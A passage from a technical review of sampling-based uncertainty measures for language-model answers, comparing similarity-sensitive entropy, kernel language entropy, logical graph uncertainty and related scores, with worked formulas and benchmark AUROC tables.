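If the similarities are cosines of vectors of length one, then $Z_{ij} = e^{-\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2/(2\tau)}$, which is Gruber and Buettner's Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 1/(2\tau)$. Their predictive kernel entropy averages the kernel values directly, while nearest-neighbor entropy takes a logarithm for each answer before averaging over answers. Both belong to Leinster and Cobbold's family of entropies, which Gallego, Vani and colleagues (2020) introduced to machine learning in *GAIT*. The family's order $\alpha$ sets how much rare items count. At order 1 the family gives $H_Z$, and at order 2 it gives minus the logarithm of the average of all $Z_{ij}$,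 which ranks questions just as predictive kernel entropy does.

The ecological form is easier to interpret than the published one. It lies between 0 and $\ln n$, and it never rises when similarities increase. Its exponential is the effective number of distinct answers, which depends strongly on $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$ this number is 2.8 for case A and 4.0 for case B, but at $\tau = 1$ it is 1.2 and 1.8. When similarities are at least 0, no $Z_{ij}$ can be below $e^{-1/\tau}$, so at $\tau = 1$ the effective number stays below 2.72 even if a model gives a thousand unrelated answers. This limit doesn't harm rankings, but it means the score can't be read as a count of meanings.

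Unlike von Neumann entropy, the formula doesn't need eigenvalues, so the similarity table doesn't have to be a kernel and can even hold plain entailment judgments. For the three answers where $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$ but $a$ doesn't match $c$, the inner sums are 2/3, 1 and 2/3, and the entropy is 0.27. Semantic entropy's grouping algorithm gives 0.64 or 0 for the same judgments, depending on which answer comes first. Miller (2026) proves in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference* that when the matches form separate groups, the result is the ordinary entropy of the groups. This is the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues without the peculiar similarity function. For such groups, replacing $p_i$ and $p_j$ with token probabilities also gives ordinary semantic entropy.

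$H_Z$ lacks a useful property of Shannon entropy. The Shannon entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, so learning something relevant lowers it on average. Miller gives a counterexample to Gallego and colleagues' conjecture that $H_Z$ also has this property whenever $Z$ is a kernel without zero eigenvalues and satisfies a form of the triangle inequality. The split that Walha and colleagues make between missing knowledge and an unclear question relies on this property, which von Neumann entropy has. If $H_Z$ replaced von Neumann entropy, the part due to the unclear question could be negative.

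### Earlier use in machine translation

Cheng and Vlachos (2024) applied this entropy to sampled text before Nguyen and colleagues did. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, they brought it from ecology to translation, where one sentence has many correct translations. Cheng and Vlachos note that semantic entropy, without its length correction, is the special case in which similarity is 1 for equivalent outputs and 0 for all others.

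They also dealt with the self-similarity problem. An output always appears among its own samples, so counting it there exaggerates how typical it is. With ten samples, it contributes at least 0.1 to its own average, even if the model would almost never produce it again. Their first estimator leaves the output out of its own average. Their second counts it at its actual probability:

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left[\, p(y_i) + \left(1 - p(y_i)\right) B_i \,\right],$$

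where $B_i$ is the average similarity between $y_i$ and the samples that differ from it. The second estimator did better at every sample size from 8 to 128 and gave more consistent rankings from run to run. A likely reason is that an output with no close neighbor has an average near 0 under the first estimator, and the logarithm turns this into a huge value that dominates the score. The drawback of the second estimator is that it needs token probabilities.

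Cheng and Vlachos found that cosine similarities between random translations of one sentence often exceeded 0.8, which makes it hard to distinguish good agreement from poor. They therefore raised each similarity to a power, which they chose on separate validation data. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and translation quality, estimated by COMETKiwi, a trained quality model. All the scores use 128 samples, and the correlations are signed so that higher is better.

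| Score | English to German | Estonian to English | Nepali to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over word sequences | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.567 |
| Average token surprisal | 0.315 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| Similarity-sensitive, plain cosine | 0.304 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| Similarity-sensitive, cosine to a tuned power | 0.487 | 0.655 | 0.676 |
| Similarity-sensitive, character overlap to a tuned power | 0.390 | 0.523 | 0.591 |

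The similarity-sensitive score was no better than much simpler ones until the similarities were raised to a power, which put it first for all three language pairs. The best powers for cosines were about 400, 150 and 400. At a power of 400, a cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.02, so only near-duplicates in embedding space still count as similar.

For similarities close to 1, raising $s$ to the power $\beta$ has nearly the same effect as the exponential in nearest-neighbor entropy with $\tau = 1/\beta$. Powers of 150 and 400 correspond to $\tau$ of about 0.007 and 0.0025. Such small values would hardly work for nearest-neighbor entropy with ten samples, because each answer's similarity to itself would outweigh its similarities to all the others.

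The choice of similarity function also made a large difference. In another test, Cheng and Vlachos graded the model's output by how many of the names in a reference translation it contained. When they defined similarity as the share of names that two outputs have in common, the rank correlation for Estonian was 0.500, against 0.239 with cosines. Using name overlap for both the similarity and the grade helps the correlation, but this match is partly the point of the test, because when names matter in an application, disagreement over names is the spread to measure.

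Others have since adapted the measure to narrower questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) uses it to study gender bias, and tunes the power so that the entropy follows the variety of grammatical genders in the translations. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel, 2024) applies it to single words to predict how long people take to read them. With similarities from word embeddings, the adapted measure improved on ordinary surprisal in two of four collections of reading times.

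### Results against semantic entropy

Nguyen and colleagues compared semantic nearest neighbor entropy with semantic entropy on five question-answering datasets, using answers from Phi-3 and Llama 3 models and ROUGE-L as the similarity function. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, their score had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. They also report gains in summarization and translation, where semantic entropy is a weak baseline because each long output tends to form its own group.

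Varying $\tau$ from 0.1 to 100 made almost no difference to the AUROC, which stayed between 0.830 and 0.832. At the upper end, the score ranks questions by average similarity, so giving close neighbors more weight does not measurably improve it. By comparison, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that replacing cosines with an entailment model raised the score's AUROC from 0.651 to 0.744 for one model that answers questions about images.

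Two four-word answers that share three words have a ROUGE-L of 0.75. At $\tau = 0.1$, the lower end of the range, this becomes a $Z$ of 0.08, so the two count as almost entirely different. Llama-3.1-8B's answers average about four words, so their score at $\tau = 0.1$ must be close to a discrete entropy over groups of nearly identical wordings. This is almost a hard partition, and it did as well as averaging the graded overlaps.

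That result makes sense if most overlaps are near 0 or 1, because the scores at both ends of the range then depend mainly on how many answers repeat one another, and they rank questions differently only in close cases. For example, groups of seven, two and one have a higher entropy than groups of six and four (0.80 against 0.67), but also a slightly higher average overlap (0.49 against 0.47). The two scores would therefore rank these questions in opposite orders, but few pairs of questions are this close.

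It does suggest that the lead over semantic entropy on these datasets has little to do with graded similarity. Comparing words instead of testing for entailment may explain more of the lead, particularly since Nguyen and colleagues also graded the answers by word overlap. The result may not extend to longer outputs or to embeddings. In the translation experiments, where cosines cluster near 1, the score was useful only for some values of the scaling parameter $\tau$, and the best values were far below 0.1.

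### A gap between two nearly identical scores

One of Nguyen and colleagues' baselines casts some doubt on the size of the improvement. This baseline, the average word overlap between pairs of answers, has an AUROC of only 0.79. Their own score at $\tau = 100$ should rank questions by the same quantity, yet its AUROC is 0.83.

The approximation at large $\tau$ is too accurate to explain this. For similarities between 0 and 1, the soft average inside the score,

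$$\tau \ln\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} \right),$$

is never below the plain average and exceeds it by at most $1/(8\tau)$, which is 0.00125 at $\tau = 100$. The two scores can therefore order a pair of questions differently only if their average overlaps are within about 0.001 of each other. Raising the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 would require a net improvement on at least 4% of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and every one of those pairs would have to be such a near-tie. Questions on which all the samples are identical tie under both scores, so they can't contribute.

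The difference must then come from what went into the two calculations. The baseline may use another version of ROUGE, treat capital letters, punctuation or empty answers differently, or use different or fewer samples. Any of these could matter when answers are four words long, because a period attached to one word can change the overlap by a quarter.

The other simple baseline, the degree score, averages entailment probabilities and also has an AUROC of 0.79. As reported, both baselines, which are plain averages of graded similarity, only match semantic entropy, and nearest-neighbor entropy beats all three by 0.04. But at $\tau = 100$, nearest-neighbor entropy is also a plain average, which makes it a version of the first baseline. Its margin over semantic entropy is no larger than the unexplained difference between these two versions. Computing both from the same table of overlaps would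 show which figure should be compared with semantic entropy.

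## When related answers are still incompatible

Every graded score falls as a model's answers become more alike, even if they still differ in meaning. This helps when two answers state the same fact at different levels of detail. It can mislead when the answers are incompatible, because their similarity lowers the score even though at most one of them can be right.

Nikitin and colleagues introduce kernel language entropy with a figure comparing two models, each giving ten answers in three groups. The groups have the same sizes and probabilities for both models, so semantic entropy is the same. The first model's answers are unrelated, while the second's are similar but not equivalent and include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace". Nikitin and colleagues argue that the second model should get a lower score because it is fairly confident that both names are good answers. But if the question asks who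 proved a particular theorem, the fact that both men worked on probability doesn't make either name more likely to be right.

### Two groups of five

Suppose five of ten answers give one name and five give another. The similarity is 1 within each group and $s$ between the groups. If $J$ is a $5 \times 5$ matrix of ones, the scaled similarity matrix is

$$K = \frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix} J & sJ \\ sJ & J \end{pmatrix},$$

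and its only nonzero eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The table gives the resulting von Neumann entropy, along with semantic embedding uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs.

| $s$ | Eigenvalues | Von Neumann entropy | Semantic embedding uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
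| 0.95 | 0.975, 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

If only one name can be right, at least five of the ten answers are wrong in every row, and discrete semantic entropy is always 0.69. Nine copies of one answer plus one unrelated answer also have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so von Neumann entropy can be the same for a model that is split evenly between two similar names and a model that gives the same name nine times out of ten.

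The objection applies only partly to kernel language entropy with its default settings, because contradictory answers get no link. The score therefore depends on whether the entailment model detects the contradiction, not on how closely related the answers are. For example, in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) asked a model who plays Ducky in the television series NCIS. The correct answer is David McCallum, but the model named five other actors, four of them from the same cast. Kernel language entropy was 1.50, well above the semantic entropy of 0.61. Cosine-based scores lack this safeguard because encoders often place contradictory sentences close together.

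### Why relatedness might still help

Many answers differ without conflicting. A model that sometimes answers "1932" and sometimes "the early 1930s" can be right both times, and a lower score is then appropriate. Such cases are common. Dong and colleagues found that, on average across eight models, 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions had at least one answer that entailed another without being entailed by it.

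The closeness of rival answers might be informative. A model that answers 1931, 1932 and 1933 probably has more information about an event than one that answers 1780, 1932 and 2005, but it is less clear whether it is also more likely to give the exact year. Graded similarity helps here only if models are right more often when their rival answers are close than when they are far apart, given the same split between groups.

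### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested the general assumption that right answers resemble other samples more than wrong answers do. They distinguish three versions:

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Sim-correct | Right answers are more similar to other right answers than wrong answers are to right ones. |
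| Sim-separate | Right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another. |
| Sim-any | Right answers are more similar to the other samples, right or wrong, than wrong answers are. |

Only sim-any leads directly to an uncertainty score, because the other two require knowing which answers are right. For each version, Xiao and colleagues used a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean similarity was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A single question often has too few answers for a reliable test, so they also divided the questions randomly into groups and counted how many groups passed.

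The tests covered eight datasets: three for question answering, two for summarization and three for text-to-SQL (turning a question into a database query). The models, from 2023 and 2024, included Granite 13B, Llama 3 8B and Code Llama 34B. Each model gave 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures. Most of the tests measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

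On all eight datasets, the difference in means was positive for all three versions and largest for sim-correct. On Natural Questions, the sim-any difference was 0.22 with the Jaccard coefficient, 0.23 with ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L, and 0.17 with Sentence-BERT cosines. When Xiao and colleagues divided that dataset into groups of about five questions, 60% of the groups still passed the test.

The grading method accounts for part of this result. For question answering and summarization, an answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L with the reference was high enough, so answers graded as right tend to share words whether or not their facts are correct. The hypothesis also held for text-to-SQL, which avoids this problem because Xiao and colleagues ran each query and compared its result with the reference query's.

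Mixing temperatures probably also helps, because high temperatures tend to make answers less accurate and more unusual. Xiao and colleagues found larger differences for question answering with mixed temperatures than with a fixed temperature of 0.25.

The study doesn't settle the dispute over related rivals, because the hypothesis can hold without any partial similarity. Suppose a model gives the same right answer six times and four different wrong answers, and different answers have zero similarity. Each right answer then has an average similarity of 5/9 to the other nine samples, and each wrong answer has 0. All three versions of the hypothesis hold, although a hard partition fully describes these answers. To test graded similarity specifically, one would have to leave out equivalent answers and check whether closeness among the rest still predicts correctness.

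Xiao and colleagues also turned sim-any into a per-answer score by averaging each answer's similarities in three ways. Their results hint that giving low similarities extra weight helps. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3 and the harmonic mean 0.18, so the last two lower the score more for a single disagreement. On CoQA, the AUROC was 0.82 with the arithmetic mean and 0.85 with either of the others. Switching from the arithmetic mean to either of the others also raised it from 0.74 to 0.76 on Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset, but on TriviaQA it was 0.80 with all three.

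These scores beat the baselines in the study, but one of those comparisons looks faulty. Eccentricity, an earlier similarity-based score, had AUROCs of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.20 on the same datasets. Values so far below 0.5 suggest that the score entered the calculation with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign would give 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, which matches the arithmetic mean on two of the three datasets.

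### Logical relations instead of relatedness

Dong and colleagues replace degrees of similarity with entailment and contradiction. Their method, logical graph uncertainty, starts with the same groups as semantic entropy. It then draws an arrow from one group to another if the first entails the second but not the reverse, so "1932" points to "the early 1930s". Groups with no arrow pointing to them are called roots and are the most specific answers.

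Each root $r$ receives its own probability plus that of every group it entails, directly or through a chain of arrows. A general answer can count toward several roots, so the method rescales the totals to sum to one. If $p(r)$ is the result and $D$ is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other, the score is

$$\mathrm{LGU} = -(1 + D) \sum_{r} p(r) \ln p(r).$$

With a single root the score is 0. If every pair of roots conflicts, the entropy doubles.

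The table compares this score with discrete semantic entropy and the heat kernel at $t = 0.3$. The values are calculated from the formulas, using shares of the samples as probabilities and assuming the classifier labels every pair correctly.

| Ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Logical graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five "1998", five "1 October 1998" | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Two groups of five, neutral to each other | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
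| Five "1998", five "1999" | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Eight "1998", one "1 October 1998", one "3 March 1998" | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.39 |

In the first three rows, the logical graph and the heat kernel give nearly the same results because the kernel's links already distinguish one-way entailment, neutrality and contradiction. The logical graph corrects semantic entropy and scores based on relatedness, but it adds little to kernel language entropy in these cases.

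The score in the last row is too high. Each of the two full dates receives the probability of the eight answers that give only the year, so each ends up with half the total. The two dates also contradict each other, which doubles the entropy. The score is therefore the same as for an even split between 1998 and 1999, although all ten answers agree on the year. The score can also be too low. If nine answers are "in the 20th century" and one is "1932", there is only one root and the score is 0, even though the model gave a specific year only once.

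Dong and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from Falcon and Llama 2 to the newer Qwen3-32B, on four question-answering datasets. Their results for SQuAD show what each part of the method contributes to the AUROC. All the scores except the heat kernel in the last column use token probabilities.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Logical graph without $D$ | Logical graph | Heat kernel |
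|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.691 | 0.712 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.714 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.743 | 0.783 |

Most of the gain over semantic entropy on this dataset comes from penalizing contradictions. On BioASQ, however, moving probability to the more specific answers raised Llama 3 8B's AUROC from 0.778 to 0.817, and adding the contradiction penalty lowered it to 0.814. Which correction matters more seems to depend on the questions.

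Across all the experiments, the logical graph had the best average AUROC rank of six methods, at 1.54. The mixture of the heat kernel and semantic entropy was close behind at 1.63, while semantic entropy alone averaged 3.08. When Dong and colleagues compared versions that don't use token probabilities, the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than the logical graph in 29 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. This is strong evidence that graded links don't do worse than strict logic, at least when the links come from an entailment model.

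The logical graph is better calibrated. After rescaling each score from 0 to 1, Dong and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.07 for the logical graph and 0.27 for the kernel mixture, with Falcon 7B on SQuAD. The difference matters mainly when there are no labeled data for recalibrating the scores.

One of Dong and colleagues' examples makes the method look better than it is. Asked how often Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics, a model gave ten conflicting answers. The logical graph score was 3.42 out of a possible 4.61 for ten answers, and semantic entropy was 2.26 out of a possible 2.30. Dong and colleagues present the higher logical graph score as a sharper warning, but semantic entropy was much closer to its maximum.

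The method also depends on the entailment classifier's consistency. In 97.0% of 4,863 cases where the classifier found that A entails B and B entails C, it also found that A entails C. When it found that A contradicts B, it also found that B contradicts A 92.8% of the time. These results support the structure of the graph, but a consistent classifier can still misjudge whether two answers conflict.

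### Contradictions between single tokens

Kernel token contradiction, the method of Dentan and colleagues, looks for conflict among the words a model might write next. For each token in an answer, it takes the 24 most probable candidates and looks up the tokens that most often appear next to each candidate on Wikipedia. If it uses four neighbors per candidate and two candidates share $c$ of them, their link strength is

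$$w = 1 - \frac{c}{4}.$$

If one candidate is the beginning of the other, the link is 1, because the model can still complete the longer word at the next step.

Relatedness therefore has opposite effects in kernel token contradiction and embedding scores. "France" and "Germany" appear in similar contexts, so an encoder tends to give them similar vectors, and cosine similarity counts them as partly in agreement. Kernel token contradiction uses the shared contexts as a sign that one word could replace the other and change the claim.

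The remaining steps turn the links into a score. The method computes the heat kernel $\kappa = e^{-\tau L}$ from the links and puts the candidates' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, on the diagonal of a matrix $\Pi$. It then computes the von Neumann entropy of

$$M = \frac{\Pi^{1/2} \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2}}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Pi^{1/2} \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2})}.$$

To score a whole claim, the method multiplies the scores of its tokens.

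Dentan and colleagues checked the Wikipedia statistics on 300 word pairs written by a language model. The average link was 0.86 for synonyms, 0.84 for pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and 0.57 for related words that can't replace each other. The order is right, but the last figure varies greatly by category. The right-hand column below is calculated from the formulas with $\tau = 0.3$. It assumes that all 24 candidates belong to one category and have its average link, and that two of them have a probability of 0.5 each. If the links were all 0, the entropy would be 0.69.

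| Category | Average link | Entropy for an even choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| European countries | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Animals | 0.83 | 0.13 |

The score is almost the highest possible for two candidates when a model's sampled answers are split between two months, but low when they are split between two animals, even though the two answers are just as incompatible in both cases.

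Improbable candidates can also hide a conflict between the leading ones. If the two leading candidates have no link to each other but full links to the other 22, the entropy is only 0.08, because heat flows between the two through the others and the method applies the probabilities only after this step. The method works better when most of the candidates conflict, as they might when the next token is part of a price.

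On 698 hand-annotated answers, kernel token contradiction had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the best entailment-based method and 0.67 for plain entropy over the candidate tokens. It had a clearer advantage in precision among the claims it flagged first, but Dentan and colleagues had selected its best settings on the same answers. On 4,673 other answers, annotated automatically, the same settings reached a precision of 0.935, which was still higher than plain token entropy (0.888) but no longer higher than the entailment-based method (0.937).

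The contradiction links work better when combined with token probabilities. Dentan and colleagues report a precision, averaged over all levels of recall, of 0.404 for the links alone, 0.452 for the token probabilities alone and 0.476 for the two combined. The main benefit over entailment is speed. At comparable accuracy, the method adds about 6% to the time needed to generate an answer and runs without a graphics processor, while the entailment-based method uses one and adds 46%.

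### Repeated errors and questions with many answers

Better handling of contradictions doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because identical answers don't conflict. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may vary less after fine-tuning, which would worsen this problem. They found weaker support for all three versions of their hypothesis with a DeepSeek model fine-tuned to write database queries than with Code Llama, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

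Questions with many correct answers cause the opposite problem. If a model names ten different desert animals, none of the answers entails another, so the logical graph has ten roots. Its score is 2.30, the same as discrete semantic entropy, if the classifier labels the answers neutral, and 4.61 if it labels them contradictory. The correct label depends on whether the question allows more than one answer, which can't be determined from the animals' names alone.

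## Whether graded similarity detects more errors than hard groups

Researchers who introduce an uncertainty score choose its settings, the datasets and the methods to compare it with, and their own score usually performs best. Results from people with no stake in a method are better evidence. These come from studies that compare existing methods, and from papers that introduce a newer score and use both semantic entropy and an older graded score as baselines.

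### Eleven scores on the same answers

McCabe and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested 11 scores on three question-answering datasets, using five instruction-tuned models from 2024 and 2025 with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer in one complete sentence and drew ten samples per question at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini compared a separate low-temperature answer with the reference answer.

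One of the 11 scores is a graded count of meanings from Lin and colleagues. It links every pair of answers by their average entailment probability, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the normalized Laplacian, and computes

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i).$$

$U$ is the number of groups if the answers fall into clean groups, but it can take any value between 1 and $n$ when similarities are partial. If each answer has a link of 1 to itself, $U$ is 1.2 for the four compatible dates in case A and 3.1 for the four protein functions in case B. McCabe and colleagues designed two of the 11 scores, both hybrids that combine $U$ with a hard partition.

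They ranked the scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from match results. Each match compared the AUROCs of two scores on one model and dataset, with random variation added to account for the limited number of questions. The table gives the 95% interval for each rank.

| Score | Treatment of similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | Graded | 1–3 |
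| Eigenvalue sum $U$ | Graded | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of meanings | Hard groups and $U$ | 1–4 |
| Entropy over word sequences | None | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | Hard groups and $U$ | 4–5 |
| Nearest-neighbor entropy | Graded word overlap | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy and three other scores from hard groups | Hard groups | 7–11 |

All five scores that use only hard groups rank below every score that uses graded similarity. This is the clearest independent evidence for graded similarity, at least for sentence-length answers.

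Entropy over word sequences ignores meaning, yet Nguyen and colleagues found that it also beat semantic entropy on longer outputs, with a PRR of 0.43 against 0.36 in summarization and 0.73 against 0.70 in translation when BERTScore graded the outputs. Dong and colleagues also asked for full sentences, but found that semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in 27 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Since a score that ignores meaning can sometimes beat semantic entropy on long answers, doing so doesn't prove that a score measures meaning well.

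The rank intervals also make the ranks look more precise than they are. McCabe and colleagues simulated 100 matches between each pair of scores for every model and dataset, and the intervals treat these matches as data. Simulating more matches would therefore narrow the intervals without any new answers. The order of the scores is more reliable than their exact ranks, and the ranks don't show how much better one score is than another.

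### Whether a better hard partition closes the gap

Discrete semantic entropy is too low when ten samples miss some of a model's possible meanings. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a small sample, and McCabe and colleagues borrowed their corrections. If $k$ groups appear among $n$ answers and $f_1$ of the groups contain only one answer, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is

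$$\hat S = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}.$$

For groups of seven, two and one, this gives $3 \times 10 / 9 = 3.3$ meanings instead of 3. A related correction by Chao and Shen raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00 in this example.

These corrections made the entropy estimates more accurate. McCabe and colleagues measured the error of estimates from ten samples against semantic entropy from 100 samples, which they treated as the true value. For Gemma 2 on BioASQ, the mean squared error was 1.64 for discrete semantic entropy, 0.96 with the Chao–Shen correction and 0.78 for the hybrid entropy. The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

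More accurate estimates did not by themselves improve error detection. The Good–Turing count and the Chao–Shen entropy both stayed in the bottom group of the ranking. Both formulas fail when every answer is in its own group, because $n - f_1$ is then 0. Another formula based only on group sizes would not help, because it would give every such question the same score.

The hybrid count handles this by using $U$ when every answer is in its own group, and otherwise the larger of $U$ and the Good–Turing estimate. It ranks between 1 and 4, while $U$ alone ranks between 1 and 3. Adding the hard partition therefore brought no visible benefit, and the graded part seems to account for most of the hybrid's performance. McCabe and colleagues value the hybrid because it is easy to read as a number of meanings, which is a reasonable argument for it but not evidence for hard groups.

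The hybrid entropy's lower rank may come from its formula. When ten answers are all in separate groups, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{10\,(\ln U)/U}{1 - (1 - 1/U)^{10}}.$$

This equals 3.47 at $U = 2$, 3.67 at $U = 4$ and 3.54 at $U = 10$. The score is therefore nearly the same for two meanings as for ten, although $U$ itself differs between them.

A better classifier might improve the groups, but there is little evidence of this so far. McCabe and colleagues had a person group GPT-4o mini's answers by meaning, using questions with several correct answers. On questions where the answers had more than one meaning, an entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs, and GPT-4o mini agreed on 84% when used as the classifier. Grouping by embedding distance agreed on 82% with a strict cutoff but 66% with a looser one.

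Changing how a hard partition is summarized can help more. Nguyen, Gupta and Le compared their radial dispersion score with a baseline, the share of the ten samples that give the most common answer. The table gives the AUROC averaged over their four models for scores they didn't design.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Share of most common answer | Semantic density | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
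| GPQA | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SciQ | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| SVAMP | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Across all 16 combinations, semantic density averages 0.763 and semantic entropy 0.697, but this gap isn't clear evidence for graded similarity. The share of the most common answer, which doesn't use degrees of similarity, averages 0.756 and beats semantic density in 8 of the 12 combinations outside GPQA.

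The exception is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the share of the most common answer detects errors little better than guessing. This is probably because answers rarely repeat, so the largest share is nearly always one in ten. Graded similarity still does somewhat better than chance on these questions, though its AUROC of about 0.6 is low. On the other three datasets, most of semantic density's lead over semantic entropy disappears when semantic density is compared with a better summary of repeated answers.

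### A reversal on short answers

Kernel language entropy did well on full sentences in both its original tests and those of McCabe and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues got a different result when they used it as a baseline for nearest-neighbor entropy. They used the same five question-answering datasets as Nikitin and colleagues, and some models from the same Llama 2 family. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the datasets. The mixture is the version of kernel language entropy that combines the heat kernel with semantic entropy.

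| Model | Discrete semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Semantic entropy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The heat kernel scores lower than discrete semantic entropy on four models and ties with it on two. Nikitin and colleagues found the opposite in 90% of their combinations with instruction-tuned models. But the reversal is narrow, since the mixture beats semantic entropy by 0.01 on every model. The heat kernel also does better by AUARC, computed from the same answers, where it is ahead of discrete semantic entropy on two models, tied on three and behind on one.

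In summarization, the heat kernel is far ahead. With Phi-3-mini, its PRR is 0.56, compared with 0.37 for discrete semantic entropy.

### Whether answer length explains the reversal

A difference in prompts could explain this. Nikitin and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, while Nguyen and colleagues asked for answers as brief as possible. Sentences leave more room for extra details that break two-way entailment, and the heat kernel gives partial credit in such cases. Answers that are only a name or number have few such details, so the kernel has little to correct.

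McCabe and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because they also asked for full sentences and the heat kernel ranked near the top.

Length alone can't explain why the heat kernel's lead is large in summarization and nearly absent in translation. The translated sentences should be much longer than the trivia answers, yet the heat kernel's PRR on translation is only 0.71, compared with 0.70 for discrete semantic entropy. One of the two summarization datasets consists of email subject lines, which are usually shorter than a full sentence. A likelier reason is that good translations of one sentence all mean the same thing and can entail each other in both directions at any length, whereas two good summaries may select different facts.

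This suggests that graded similarity helps when answers overlap in content without being equivalent. Dong and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, because all their answers were full sentences. They used the mixture only as a baseline for their own logical graph score. The mixture had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset and tied in the other, with an average gain of 0.027. The table compares this gain with the share of questions that had one-way entailment between answers, both averaged over eight models. The gains are calculated from Dong and colleagues' results.

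| Dataset | Questions with one-way entailment | Gain of the mixture over semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64% | 0.008 |
| BioASQ | 81% | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 88% | 0.030 |
| SQuAD | 93% | 0.046 |

The gain rises with the share of questions that have one-way entailment, although four datasets are too few to establish a rule. Semantic entropy averages 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on SQuAD, so there was also less room for improvement on TriviaQA. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern for their own score, whose gain over semantic entropy correlated with the same share at 0.57.

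### How the answers were graded

The two studies that disagree about the heat kernel also graded answers differently. Nikitin and colleagues used a language model as a judge, while Nguyen and colleagues used F1, a word-overlap measure, with a threshold of 50%. Kuhn and colleagues, Gruber and Buettner, and Qiu and Miikkulainen counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L with a reference exceeded 0.3. In the independent tests, McCabe and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used language models as judges.

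Grading answers by a word-overlap threshold can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. ROUGE-L and F1 give the same value in the examples below because the shared words appear in the same order.

| Reference | Model's answer | Overlap | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | F1 of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming | Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | 0.33 | Correct | Wrong |
| Fleming | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 | 0.29 | Wrong | Wrong |
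| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1999 | 0.67 | Correct | Correct |

The first two answers are right and the third is wrong. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes the ROUGE-L test only if it has at most five words, and the F1 test only if it has at most three. McCabe and colleagues avoided overlap grading because the references in HotpotQA are very short and some models write longer answers than others without being less accurate.

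Random grading errors would make every score look worse but wouldn't change their order, which only errors related to the scores could reverse. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the grader mislabels a random 10% of both right and wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.80 then falls to 0.74 and one of 0.75 falls to 0.70, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04.

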